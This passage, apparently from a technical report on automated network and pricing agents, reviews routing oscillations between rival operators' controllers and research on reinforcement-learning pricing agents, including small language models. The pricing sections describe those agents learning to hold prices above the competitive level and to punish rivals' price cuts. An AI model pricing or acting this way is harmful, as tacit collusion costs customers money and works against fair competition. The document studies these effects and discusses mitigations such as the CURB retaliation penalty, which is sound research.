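| 1/4 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5... | 100, 0 |
| 0.4 | 100, 20, 4, 0.8... | 100, −60, 36, −22... |
| 1/2 | 100, 0 | 100, −100, 100, −100... |
| 0.6 | 100, −20, 4, −0.8... | 100, −140, 196, −274... |

With n operators, each round multiplies the imbalance by 1 − 2nk, so the swings die out only if k is below 1/n. At k = 1/2, a single operator corrects the imbalance in one round, but two operators oscillate indefinitely. Above 1/2, two operators make the swings grow until they have no more traffic to move. At k = 1/4, two operators settle in one round, while one alone takes a few. An engineer who tests an agent alone would therefore choose 1/2, which causes lasting oscillation once a rival installs the same product.

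Both operators in this example want equal loads, and either would leave the links alone once the loads were equal. Each agent expects every move to help, whereas an operator that punishes its rival after a false alarm accepts a loss to deter the rival. With k = 1/2, freezing one agent would also end the swings, because the other would close the gap with its next move.

Operators could also avoid the swings by taking turns. The first operator would close the gap, leaving nothing for the second to correct. The swings happen because operators act at the same time or on old measurements, and in real networks measurements take time.

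Gao, Dovrolis and Zegura (2006), in *Avoiding Oscillations due to Intelligent Route Control Systems*, simulated controllers modelled on commercial products. Each controller belongs to a separate network that buys access from several providers. The controller measures the available paths for one second and then moves its traffic to the best one. In one simulation, each of two links started with 10 such controllers and 10 flows that never moved. The controllers began to switch links together, and the load swung back and forth every two seconds.

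The controllers had started at random moments within the second, but this didn't stop them from moving together. If one controller decides a tenth of a second after another, nine of its ten measurements date from before the other's move, so it often makes the same move. Even a lone controller can switch back and forth if it chooses paths by packet loss, because the path it joins gets worse and the path it leaves recovers. Measuring spare capacity prevents this, since a controller with 5 Mbit/s to send can rule out a path with only 4 Mbit/s to spare.

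Scherrer and Perrig (2020), in *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures*, work out the effect of old information exactly, for a very large number of small users and two identical paths. If every user moves to the path that looked cheaper T time units ago, the load oscillates for any T above zero. The share of traffic on a path peaks at

1 − 1 / (2e^(rT))

where r is how often each user reconsiders. With r = 0.3 and T = 2, each path's share swings between 27% and 73%. Older information makes the swings both wider and slower.

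### A two-day oscillation

This has happened between real operators. Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson (2005), in *Negotiation-Based Routing Between Neighboring ISPs*, report that two large internet providers once oscillated for two days, an incident they knew of from a private communication. They adapt it into an example in which provider A sends traffic to provider B over three links:

1. The middle link fails, and A moves the affected traffic to the bottom link, which overloads B's network.
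2. B asks for some of the traffic at the top link instead, which overloads A's network.
3. A moves the traffic back to the bottom link, and B is overloaded again.

Sending one flow over the top link and another over the bottom one would solve the problem. But B can't tell which flows A can send over the top link, and A can't see where B runs out of capacity. In the real incident, people at the two firms had to fix the problem by hand.

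Balon and Leduc describe a slower version. Many operators use software that adjusts the weights of their internal links to spread traffic evenly. New weights can change which exit is nearest, so traffic enters the neighbour's network at different points. The neighbour's software may then re-optimise its own weights and disrupt the first network's traffic in turn. Balon and Leduc raise this as a danger but have not observed it, and they leave it as an open problem.

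Their data do show that such software can easily mispredict its own effects. In a European network, 97% of destinations, accounting for 36% of the traffic on average, could shift to another exit in this way. In the worst case they simulated, a conventional optimiser predicted a load of 19% of capacity on one small link. The shifts it left out would have raised the load to 160% before any neighbour reacted.

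### Learning agents in congestion games

A learning agent's learning rate plays a similar role to k, setting how strongly each result changes the agent's next choice. If the rate is too high, the agents' choices may not even settle into a regular oscillation.

Readers can check this by hand in a congestion game, where an option's cost rises as more traffic uses it. Let x be the share of traffic on the first of two links, and let the links' costs be 3x and 7(1 − x), again invented numbers. The costs are equal at x = 0.7. All agents start alike and use the same learning rule, multiplicative weights. After each round they multiply each link's weight by e^(−rate × cost), then divide their traffic in proportion to the weights.

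Close to the balance point, the agents settle if the rate is below about 0.95. At a rate of 2, the share on the first link can go from 99.97% to 88%, then 16%, then 99.99%. This sequence meets the condition of a theorem often summed up as "period three implies chaos", because it falls twice and then climbs back to or above its starting point. At this rate, the game therefore has cycles of every length, and also starting points from which the traffic never settles into any cycle.

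Lowering the rate over time removes the problem. Avramopoulos (2018) proves in *On incremental deployability* that learners who follow this rule converge on a sufficiently strong kind of equilibrium if the rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. The balanced division of traffic in routing games is this kind of equilibrium under mild assumptions. But an agent whose rate has shrunk almost to zero will respond slowly when a link fails.

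### Damping and randomness

Routers can slow an oscillation with route-flap damping, which makes them ignore a route for a while if it changes too often. Griffin and colleagues object that damping only makes a policy conflict run in "slow motion" and gives administrators too little information to find its source.

Damping works better against oscillations driven by load, where a stable outcome exists but the agents keep failing to reach it. Gao and colleagues let each controller switch to the better path only with some probability. Any probability between 0.1% and 10% kept the controllers from switching all at once, and packet loss fell to a tenth or less of its level when they always switched.

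That holds for steady background traffic. When the background traffic shifted every few seconds, the controllers did best by hardly reacting. When it shifted every 5 to 30 seconds, a 50% chance of switching worked better than 5% or 10%, because controllers with the lower chances missed much of the benefit. When shifts were rarer, the lower chances worked better again. No single setting suits every network, and to choose one, an operator would have to know how long its congestion usually lasts.

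It is less clear whether a selfish operator would choose to be cautious. In simulations by Gao and colleagues it would, because when controllers that switched at random made up 5% of the total, they lost only about 40% as much traffic as the rest. Scherrer and Perrig reach the opposite conclusion. If everyone else moves cautiously towards the less congested path, a user that switches immediately benefits from it for longer. Caution then helps other users rather than the cautious one, much like keeping to one's half of a radio band.

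The models differ in who chooses the paths. In Scherrer and Perrig's model, each user is too small to affect the load, so switching hastily does not hurt that user. In the simulations, hasty controllers congest the path they all switch to. A large operator moves enough traffic to be affected by its own haste, so the simulations are probably the better guide to rival operators, though a small operator might still switch hastily without harming itself.

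Scherrer and Perrig propose that the network restrain users who won't restrain themselves. In one scheme, the network drops packets from users who haven't registered for the path they are using, and it lets only a limited number move to the lower-cost path in each interval. They prove that selfish users would comply. However, when a path fails, its users are stuck on it until the network notices and lifts the restriction. A second scheme lets users register for a backup path, at a cost.

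### Negotiated routing

In Nexit, a framework by Mahajan and colleagues, two neighbouring providers instead agree on routes before they move traffic. Each provider scores every possible link for every flow. In the simulations, scores ran from −10 to 10, with 0 for the flow's default link. Providers don't have to explain their scores, so they can keep their costs and network layouts private. They exchange scores and take turns proposing a link for one flow, normally the pairing with the highest combined score. The other provider can refuse the proposal. Either can update its scores as links fill up, and either can stop when it has nothing more to gain.

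In the example with the failed link, A proposes the bottom link for the flow it cannot send over the top link. B accepts, then updates its scores because adding a second flow would overload the bottom link. B proposes the top link for the other flow and A agrees, so the cycle never starts.

In simulations with measured maps of 65 providers' networks, negotiation offered little benefit in ordinary operation, shortening the distance traffic travelled by about 4% for half of the provider pairs. The gains were much larger after a link failure. In half of those cases, the usual routing put at least twice as much extra strain on the sending provider's worst-hit link as the best possible routing would have. Negotiation came close to the best possible result. When the sender instead rebalanced its traffic without consulting the receiver, the strain on the receiver more than doubled in 10% of cases.

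Negotiation also keeps providers from ending up worse off than before, because under Nexit they can always fall back on the default routes. A central planner who minimised total distance would have left about a third of the providers worse off, and those firms would have no reason to take part. Lying about the scores didn't help, at least with the strategies tested. The honest side saw no more benefit and stopped negotiating early, so the liar gained less than it would have by being honest.

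Nexit requires providers to agree a contract on how to negotiate, disclose some information to a competitor, and spend time negotiating. If a link fails and there is no spare path, the sender has to reroute first and negotiate afterwards, at the risk of briefly overloading its neighbour. Nexit also handles only two providers at a time, so it does not cover a circle of three like Bad Gadget. Mahajan presented a follow-up called Wiser, in which both providers again control the choice of path, at a meeting of North American operators, according to notes from the meeting (NANOG, 2006).

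### How often it happens

Lasting oscillation appears to be rare on today's internet, but nobody has a proper count. *BGP updates in 2025* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports that an unstable block of addresses takes 20 to 45 seconds on average to settle after a change. Fewer than 5% of the unstable blocks caused half of all updates in December 2025, and 50 networks accounted for a third of all updates.

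These figures cover changes of every kind, from broken cables to faulty software, and the cause is rarely visible from outside. APNIC's *BGP updates in 2024* (2025) gives no clear explanation for why the overall rate of updates rose and then fell in recent years. In *Noisy prefixes in BGP*, Smith (2025), from the routing data project RouteViews, can only speculate about the noisiest address blocks. The possible causes he lists include internal routers that fail to converge and "a script gone mad". He doubts that automatic load balancers cause the worst cases, since they produce only a steady background noise.

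The low rate may be partly due to conditions that agents would change. Operators mostly follow the Gao–Rexford rules because doing so serves their commercial interests, and people adjust routes slowly and can phone a neighbouring operator when something looks odd. An agent that re-ranks routes by load every few seconds has neither safeguard unless its engineers build them in.

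## Simulated pricing agents: do they collude, and does retaliation hold prices up?

Game theory shows that a threat of retaliation can keep prices high, but not whether agents would learn to make such threats. Economists study this in simulated markets, where they can train two agents against each other for millions of periods, then stop the training and force one agent to cut its price. In most of these experiments, prices settle well above the competitive level. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason matters for two operators whose agents learn separately and then meet.

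### The game and the learning rule

Most of this work uses a market set up by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, both choose a price at the same time from a list of 15 between 1.43 and 1.97. Firm 1 then sells

quantity = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

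where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. A firm that charges more than its rival loses customers gradually. Nobody's service slows down when a firm gains customers, as it would on a shared radio band.

The Nash equilibrium price is 1.473, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.925. Each firm earns 0.337 per period at the monopoly price and 0.223 at the Nash price. A firm that cuts to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.925 earns 0.412, and the rival's profit falls to 0.200. By the formula for trigger strategies, a threat to return to the Nash price forever would deter this cut at any discount factor above about 0.4. The agents' discount factor is 0.95, so such a threat would easily deter the cut if their strategies included one.

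The collusion index is (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473). An average price of 1.70, for example, gives an index of 0.50.

The agents learn by a method called Q-learning. Each has a table with a row for every state of the market and a column for every price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and the best-looking prices afterwards. After each period, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

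new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × highest estimate in the next state)

Suppose an agent's estimate for a price cut is 6.50. It makes the cut and earns 0.41, but the rival then lowers its own price. The highest estimate in the new state is 6.00, so the agent's estimate for the cut falls to 6.44. If this happens often enough, the agent stops cutting its price, although its program contains no instructions about rivals or threats.

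An agent also has to try prices that look bad, in case the estimates are wrong. It starts by choosing almost entirely at random, and the share of random choices falls to about 37% after 250,000 periods and 2% after a million.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues found that these agents consistently learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. This also happened when the firms had unequal costs or demand, when there were more than two firms, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

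Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained agent to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival also cut its price, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the next few periods. The researchers interpret the rival's response as punishment, because it made the first agent's cut unprofitable and resembled the temporary retaliation in game-theory models. If they are right, the agents learned to collude and to enforce the collusion by retaliating.

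### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in this market for two million periods each and then switched off learning. The average index was 0.67. When they forced one agent to undercut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both prices returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 periods on average. These results strongly support the original observation.

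Next they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. This could only bring the rival more customers, yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51, and both then returned to their old prices. Epivent and Lambin had found the same earlier. No known human cartel punishes a member for charging too much. But a rule of cutting prices after any unexpected price change could in principle sustain high prices, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, so this test alone doesn't rule out punishment.

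The return to high prices is weaker evidence than it looks. Once learning stops, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, all 225 possible pairs of prices lead to the same final price or cycle, so prices would return there after any disturbance. Even pairs of agents with random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs.

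The agents also did badly against an opponent programmed to punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso designed it to charge a high price until it was undercut, then the Nash price forever. Of the 2,048 trained agents, 77% undercut it within four periods and never got the high price back. Most had evidently not learned that undercutting is dangerous in general.

The most important test is whether cheating pays. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs. On average it gained 0.035 at once and cost 0.208 later, in discounted profit. But a firm can do more than cut its price once and go back to its old habits. With the rival's table frozen, its reaction to every pair of prices is known, so one can calculate the best plan exactly by finding, for each of the 225 states, the price that maximises

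profit now + 0.95 × value of the next state

The best plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's existing behaviour on average. Only one pair had both agents already responding to each other as profitably as possible. In five further pairs, trained until their behaviour stopped changing as Calvano and colleagues had done, the best plan still earned 10.4% more.

Calvano and colleagues had also checked for profitable deviations, and found their agents gave up only 0.2% of profit on average. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand it, that check changes one price and assumes the agent then carries on as before, so it can miss a profitable deviation that takes several price changes.

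Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither agent tries the profitable deviations. That fits their results well, but the paper's title goes somewhat too far, because the rival's response does deter a single price cut, which is probably the first thing a pricing manager would try. It would not deter an operator that had recorded how a rival's frozen agent reacts and could work out a longer plan.

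### Cloned markets and small language models

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a running market, including its agents, their histories and the random numbers still to come. They force one firm in the copy to change its price for one period, then compare the rival's behaviour in the two markets. For example, both firms might be charging 1.81 when one is made to cut its price to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival also charges 1.63 a period later, its response is 1 per unit of the cut.

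An ordinary competitor also lowers its price after a rival's cut, because its own best price is now lower. In this market, it would lower its price by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that and the original cut is unprofitable. Q-learners met both conditions, with a response of 1.3 per unit and a cut that lost them money. Like the agents in the larger audit, they also cut their prices after a forced rise.

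Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) calculate in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* that ordinary competition accounts for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in their experiment, counting only cases in which the rival could detect the price cut.

Q-learners do not punish deviations in every market. Tran and Yu also put them in a market where two traders know the true value of an asset and buy or sell it among uninformed traders. Large orders move the price against the trader, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. The learners' trading moved 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but when one was forced to deviate, its rival did not respond, and the deviation was profitable. The uninformed orders add noise to profits, so a large order sometimes loses money by chance, and the agent then stops trying large orders. A single learner with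 no rival trades too little for the same reason. Data on network congestion are also noisy, so an operator's agent might compete less aggressively for this reason, without any threat from a rival.

Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning to train small language models in the pricing game, mainly one with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, that model charged far more than a monopolist would, regardless of what its rival did. The pricing strategy it learned depended on the rival it trained against.

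| Rival in training | What the agent learned | Two copies of the agent together |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup over cost | Near the Nash price, and a cut gets no response |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | To keep its price high | Twice the cost, but a 10% cut gets no response and pays |
| A rival that often undercuts | To match each cut | Usually twice the cost, and the other copy matches a 10% cut |

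The agent in the middle row learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, because the rival it trained against never cut its price first. Two copies of this agent charged the same high price as two copies of the agent that matches price cuts, and earned almost the same profit. Both pairs rarely change their prices, so an investigator with only price records could not tell which pair would retaliate.

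The agents that match price cuts enforce their high price only weakly. Tran and Yu trained nine of them from different random starting points and paired each with a copy of itself. Seven pairs kept a high price, and in four of those a 10% cut lost money, though in two of the four the loss was small. The remaining two pairs drove their prices down to about cost or below. With only nine agents, the true share that would make a 10% cut unprofitable could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. In the pairs that kept a high price, a 20% cut lost money, but a 2% or 5% cut was generally profitable even though the other copy matched it.

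A full price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned more than matching its cuts, but none of the nine agents learned to start one. Each tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances, too rarely to learn from it. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one of every ten responses to a price cut, the agent learned the strategy in all four seeds, though in three it mostly limited price wars to situations like those in training. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience.

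### Two tests of deviation

The two papers' results for Q-learners agree on the test they share, although the papers seem to disagree about punishment. Tran and Yu report it, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso deny that any exists.

| Forced deviation | Agents | Effect on the deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| One-period cut | Q-learners (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso) | Loss in 92% of pairs |
| One-period cut | Q-learners (Tran and Yu) | Loss on average |
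| Best plan over many periods | Q-learners (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso) | Gain of 17.5% on average |

Part of the difference comes from the deviations they test. Tran and Yu examine one-period deviations and do not calculate the best multi-period plan. The rest comes from how they define enforcement. Tran and Yu count any rule that responds to a price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable, even if the agent is only copying a number. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that no deviation be profitable, which is closer to how game theorists define an equilibrium. By that standard, the language models that match price cuts also fail, because small cuts are profitable.

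The right test for a regulator depends on what rivals are likely to do. An agent that makes short promotions unprofitable can keep prices up if other operators only ever try short promotions, but it may not keep them up against a rival that plans many periods ahead.

### High prices without threats

One explanation for high prices is poor exploration. As an agent makes fewer random choices, it keeps visiting the same few states, and its estimates for the rest remain guesses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by giving agents more prices to choose from without training them for longer, so the agents had less experience with each price on average. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Real operators can set prices to the cent, so an index of 0.67 probably overstates what such agents would reach with the same amount of training.

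Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had earlier let agents update their estimates for every possible price, including those they didn't charge. When the agents were set to maximize only current profit, prices fell to the competitive level. An operator's agent would need a good model of customer demand to update its estimates this way. With a poor model, it might keep its price high by mistake.

Correlated errors in the agents' learning may also raise prices. Two agents that compete repeatedly learn from the same series of prices. If one tries a high price and both earn well, each raises its estimate of the profit from the price it was charging. Their estimates can drift upwards together without either agent reacting to the other. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

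Arslan and colleagues tested whether repeatedly meeting the same rival affects agents' profits. They trained groups of four agents that set prices using Q-learning tables. Some agents kept one rival throughout, while others were randomly assigned a rival at the end of each episode, which lasted about 50 periods on average. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, agents with a permanent rival scored 0.27 higher than the others over the course of training.

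In half of the runs, the agents could not see their rival's prices, so they could not retaliate against a cut. Permanent partners still scored 0.53, compared with 0.23 for agents with changing partners. Random prices would have scored 0.38, so part of the gap arose because agents with changing partners became more competitive. Arslan and colleagues had not planned this breakdown, but the gap appeared in all ten comparisons. In 80% of the cases tested for permanent partners, a price cut would have raised profit immediately and drawn no response from the rival. A check for missed profits would therefore catch most of these prices, which an auditor looking only for retaliation would miss.

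The evidence that coupling causes this is mixed. The effect vanished, as expected, when the group had only two agents and so could not change partners. But about half of the similarity between partners' tables in the hidden-price runs also appeared between agents that had never met. Only about half of the predictions were correct in direction. An agent that meets several rivals may instead be adapting to their average behaviour, which is more competitive.

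Calvano and his co-authors replied in 2023 that the high prices in their market are genuine collusion, because they depend on how much weight the agents put on future profit and are accompanied by price wars. Tran and Yu's results partly support them. Q-learners that maximized only current profit did not respond measurably to a forced price cut or rise, even though they explored in the same way. Poor exploration alone therefore doesn't explain the price war, though it may still explain why the agents don't discover profitable deviations.

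Threats of retaliation and agents' mistakes can therefore both keep prices high in the same market. Agents could learn to punish cuts in published retail tariffs. Negotiated roaming rates are usually confidential, so the roaming market is closer to the simulation runs with hidden prices. The same few partners might keep roaming rates high without any retaliation.

### Training agents not to retaliate

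The retaliation penalty in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* is the main part of a training method called CURB. The software keeps a record of the last 500 periods and counts any rival price below the recent median as a deviation. It then compares the distribution of the agent's prices after deviations with the distribution after other rival prices, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

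Suppose an agent charges 1.80 in 90% of periods and 1.50 in the other 10% after a normal price. After a low price, it charges 1.80 in only 20% of periods and 1.50 in the other 80%. The distance between these two distributions is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the agent loses 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of a firm's monopoly profit in every period. This is about as much as it could gain by moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price, so retaliating is no longer worthwhile.

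Two agents that charge the monopoly price whatever happens never incur the penalty. CURB therefore also gives each agent, every 100 periods, five made-up experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not respond. The index was 0.88 without either measure and below 0.01 with both. The penalty alone reduced it part of the way, and the made-up experiences alone barely changed it.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the penalty, and only collusion between two firms that is sustained by punishment. In simulation, the method also worked with three firms. The paper assumes that punishment sustains Q-learners' high prices, citing the price wars that Calvano and colleagues observed, but the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso casts doubt on this assumption. CURB's success does not establish whether punishment keeps prices high, because the made-up experiences also show agents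 profitable price cuts that they had failed to explore.

The penalty would also discourage some normal competition, because a firm that lowers its price only to win back customers is also reacting to a rival's cut. In the simulations, every agent has the penalty. If only one operator adopted it, a rival could undercut that operator's agent with less risk of a response, so a regulator would probably have to require it of all operators.

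### When agents trained apart meet

Rival operators would probably not train their agents together. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes that free exploration, which simulations usually allow, would cause large losses in a real market. Training in a real market would also be slow, since two million periods would take almost four years at one price a minute. Operators therefore have good reason to train their agents in private simulations first.

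Q-learners that train apart mostly fail to coordinate. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen agents from different training runs, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. An agent's Q-table is reliable only in the states that its old partner used to produce, and a new partner soon leads it into other states. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) had found the same loss of coordination in a similar market.

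Training with several partners may not help agents much in colluding with strangers. In a test by Arslan and colleagues, agents trained with changing partners lost 0.18 on the profit scale when they met complete strangers, and agents trained with one permanent partner lost 0.28, but this difference is too uncertain to show that varied training helps.

Agents that keep learning after they meet are a greater concern. When Calvano and colleagues matched their agents with new rivals and let them keep learning, the gain in profit fell from 85% of the monopoly level to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Ten thousand periods take 27 years if an operator changes its price once a day, but only about a week if agents quote a new rate every minute.

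Collusion can carry over to new partners more easily when agents are designed similarly. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* reports that high prices can survive a change of partner when agents are restricted in what they can base their prices on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe one version in which each agent remembers only its own last price, so it can't retaliate. Rival firms could in principle agree on such restrictions, or get them by buying the same product.

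Language models may also need less shared training to keep prices high. Tran and Yu paired an agent that had trained against the undercutting rival with one that had trained against the copying rival. Both charged twice their cost from the start. One agent matches price cuts, which made undercutting it unprofitable, but the other never responded to cuts. Although they had trained separately, they shared a base model and settled on the same round number. That number depended partly on the currency unit. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten and paired agents with their own copies, several pairs no longer kept a high price.

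## Simulated operators that price service on a shared band

Most simulations of pricing agents leave out the congestion that customers cause on a shared radio band. Zai and Berry included it in two papers from September 2026. Some of their agents also learned to charge more than the competitive price, though a higher price relieves congestion on a crowded band.

### The market

In the main model, one incumbent has a licensed band to itself and several entrants share a second band. Customers compare delivered prices (fee plus congestion cost) and join the cheapest operator. The congestion cost is the number of customers on a band divided by its bandwidth. For their theoretical benchmarks, Zai and Berry assume a simple demand curve:

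delivered price that customers will accept = 1 − X

Here X is the share of potential customers that the operators serve between them. At a delivered price of 0.6, for example, 40% of them buy service. The agents have no access to this formula.

All customers on the entrants' band face the same congestion, so they choose whichever entrant charges the lowest fee. Entrants that compete on price therefore undercut each other until the fee reaches zero, which is also their cost in the model. The incumbent can still charge a fee because its own band is less crowded.

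Operators can also compete on quantity. Each then decides how many customers to serve, and fees adjust until that many people sign up. No operator can take a rival's customers by undercutting, since the rival's fee would fall too, so fees stay higher than under price competition, even without collusion. Zai and Berry mostly simulate a market with two entrants, a licensed bandwidth of 2, and a shared bandwidth of 1. The fees below come from their formulas, and the other rows are calculated from the model.

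| | Price competition (Nash) | Quantity competition (Nash) | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's fee | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Entrants' fee | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Delivered price | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Incumbent's revenue | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Each entrant's revenue | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Customers' surplus | 0.195 | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| Total welfare | 0.258 | 0.281 | 0.258 |

Customers' surplus is the value they get from the service minus its delivered price, and total welfare is that surplus plus the operators' revenue. At equilibrium, customers' surplus is about a third lower when operators compete on quantity than when they compete on price.

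### What the agents learned

Each operator's agent is a deep Q-network, which uses a small neural network instead of a Q-table to estimate the value of each action from the recent history. The agent chooses from ten evenly spaced prices or quantities. With three operators, ten possible prices and two remembered rounds, a table would need a million rows. The agent stores past rounds and trains on random samples of them. The reported results are averages over six runs.

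Agents with no memory of past actions settled on the lowest price available. Those that could see previous rounds charged more, and the price rose with the length of their memory. When competing on quantity, the entrants stayed close to equilibrium.

The incumbent stayed near its equilibrium in both games, but this is not very informative because its most profitable fee hardly depends on what the entrants do. In the price game, that fee equals (1 + entrants' fee) / 4. If the entrants raised their fee from 0 to 0.35, the incumbent's best reply would rise only from 0.25 to about 0.34, which is roughly one step on the scale of ten available prices.

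### Why quantity competition looked safer

Zai and Berry attribute the difference to the quantity game being a potential game. In such a game, a single number can be defined that rises whenever any operator makes a change that raises its own revenue. Profitable changes therefore can't cycle, as they do in Bad Gadget. But this reasoning covers operators that respond only to the current round. An agent with memory could still learn to serve fewer customers for as long as its rivals do the same.

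A simpler explanation, based on the benchmark table, may be that the entrants have little to gain from colluding in the quantity game. Each earns 0.031 both at the equilibrium and in the cartel, so only the incumbent would gain from full collusion. If the two entrants limited their customer numbers together without the incumbent, their revenue would rise by only an eighth, even if the incumbent did not react. In the price game, by contrast, the cartel raises each entrant's revenue from zero to 0.031.

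Other studies of quantity competition disagree with one another. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), two Q-learners without memory, and so with no way to retaliate, chose 2.95 units on average, where the equilibrium is 3. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Calvano and his co-authors later found collusion in a quantity game with two firms and random demand. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Possnig's theoretical result that quantity-setting agents can reach a collusive equilibrium if they see more than the last period's price. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work from 2005 in which even simple adaptive rules drifted close to monopoly output. A regulator should probably not rely on quantity competition to prevent collusion.

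### The same games without congestion

Zai and Berry also ran both games with two operators and no congestion.

| | Learned by the two agents | Nash | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price game: fee | 0.233 and 0.249 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Price game: customers | 0.416 and 0.424 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Price game: revenue | 0.067 and 0.063 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Quantity game: fee | 0.334 and 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| Quantity game: customers | 0.335 and 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
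| Quantity game: revenue | 0.108 and 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

The price-setters score nearly 0.5 on the collusion index and the quantity-setters about 0, because the index measures each game against its own competitive benchmark. The price-setters still charged less, so customers would prefer them.

Customers paid even less than the average fees suggest. Total revenue in the price game was 0.130 from 0.840 customers, or about 0.155 each. The two agents' fees often differed, and in those rounds the more expensive operator sold nothing. The index is about 0.3 when calculated from the price customers actually paid.

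Zai and Berry conclude that congestion fundamentally alters the incentives of learning agents. Their comparison gives this little support, since price-setters ended up above equilibrium and quantity-setters close to it both with and without congestion. Congestion does clearly change how a high price affects welfare.

### Congestion as a toll

The model can be worked out by hand when there is no incumbent and the shared bandwidth is 1. These figures are calculated from its equations, not taken from simulations.

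| Fee | Customers served | Delivered price | Customers' surplus | Operators' revenue | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 (cartel) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.156 |

When service is free, half of potential customers join. The last one to join values the service at 0.5 and loses 0.5 to congestion, so she gains nothing but slows everyone else down. A fee keeps such customers away. The best fee equals the total congestion loss that one more customer causes the others, which is 1/3 here. Economists call this fee a congestion toll.

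Customers still lose, because the operators keep the fee. If a regulator collected the fee of 1/3 and refunded it to the public, customers' surplus and the refund would total 0.167, more than the 0.125 customers get when service is free.

Zai and Berry measure the effect on welfare with a ratio they call the price of collusion, which is total welfare at the competitive equilibrium divided by total welfare under collusion. Below 1, collusion raises total welfare. At the full cartel price and with a shared bandwidth of W, the ratio works out as

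price of collusion = 4W / (3W + 2)

This gives 0.8 for a bandwidth of 1, exactly 1 for a bandwidth of 2, and 1.25 for a bandwidth of 10. The best toll is 1 / (W + 2), so it shrinks as the band gets wider, while the cartel always charges 1/2. Collusion therefore raises welfare only where spectrum is scarce. With the incumbent in the market and bandwidths of 2 and 1, the two effects cancel out and total welfare is 0.258 under both price competition and a cartel, but the cartel reduces customers' surplus by almost two thirds.

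### Whether the ratio of 0.886 measures collusion

For two trained entrants without an incumbent, Zai and Berry report a price of collusion of about 0.886 and interpret it as tacit collusion that slightly improves welfare. The model gives exactly this ratio of competitive welfare to welfare under the agents' pricing if the competitive fee is 0.05 (welfare 0.137) and the agents charge 0.15 (welfare 0.154).

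A shorter companion paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026), uses ten fees from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. Two operators that both charge 0.15 earn 0.032 each. If one of them cuts its fee to 0.05, it takes the whole market but earns only 0.024. Charging 0.15 is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a single round, and neither operator needs a threat of retaliation to stay there. The companion paper's agents settled on this price under the same conditions for which the main paper reports 0.886. The reported welfare gain probably comes from the coarse list of fees, because 0.15 would no longer be an equilibrium if operators could undercut by a hundredth.

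The no-congestion results may have the same explanation. If those agents chose from the same ten fees, 0.15 was also a one-round equilibrium without congestion. Two operators charging that fee would each serve 0.425 customers and earn 0.064, almost exactly what the agents averaged.

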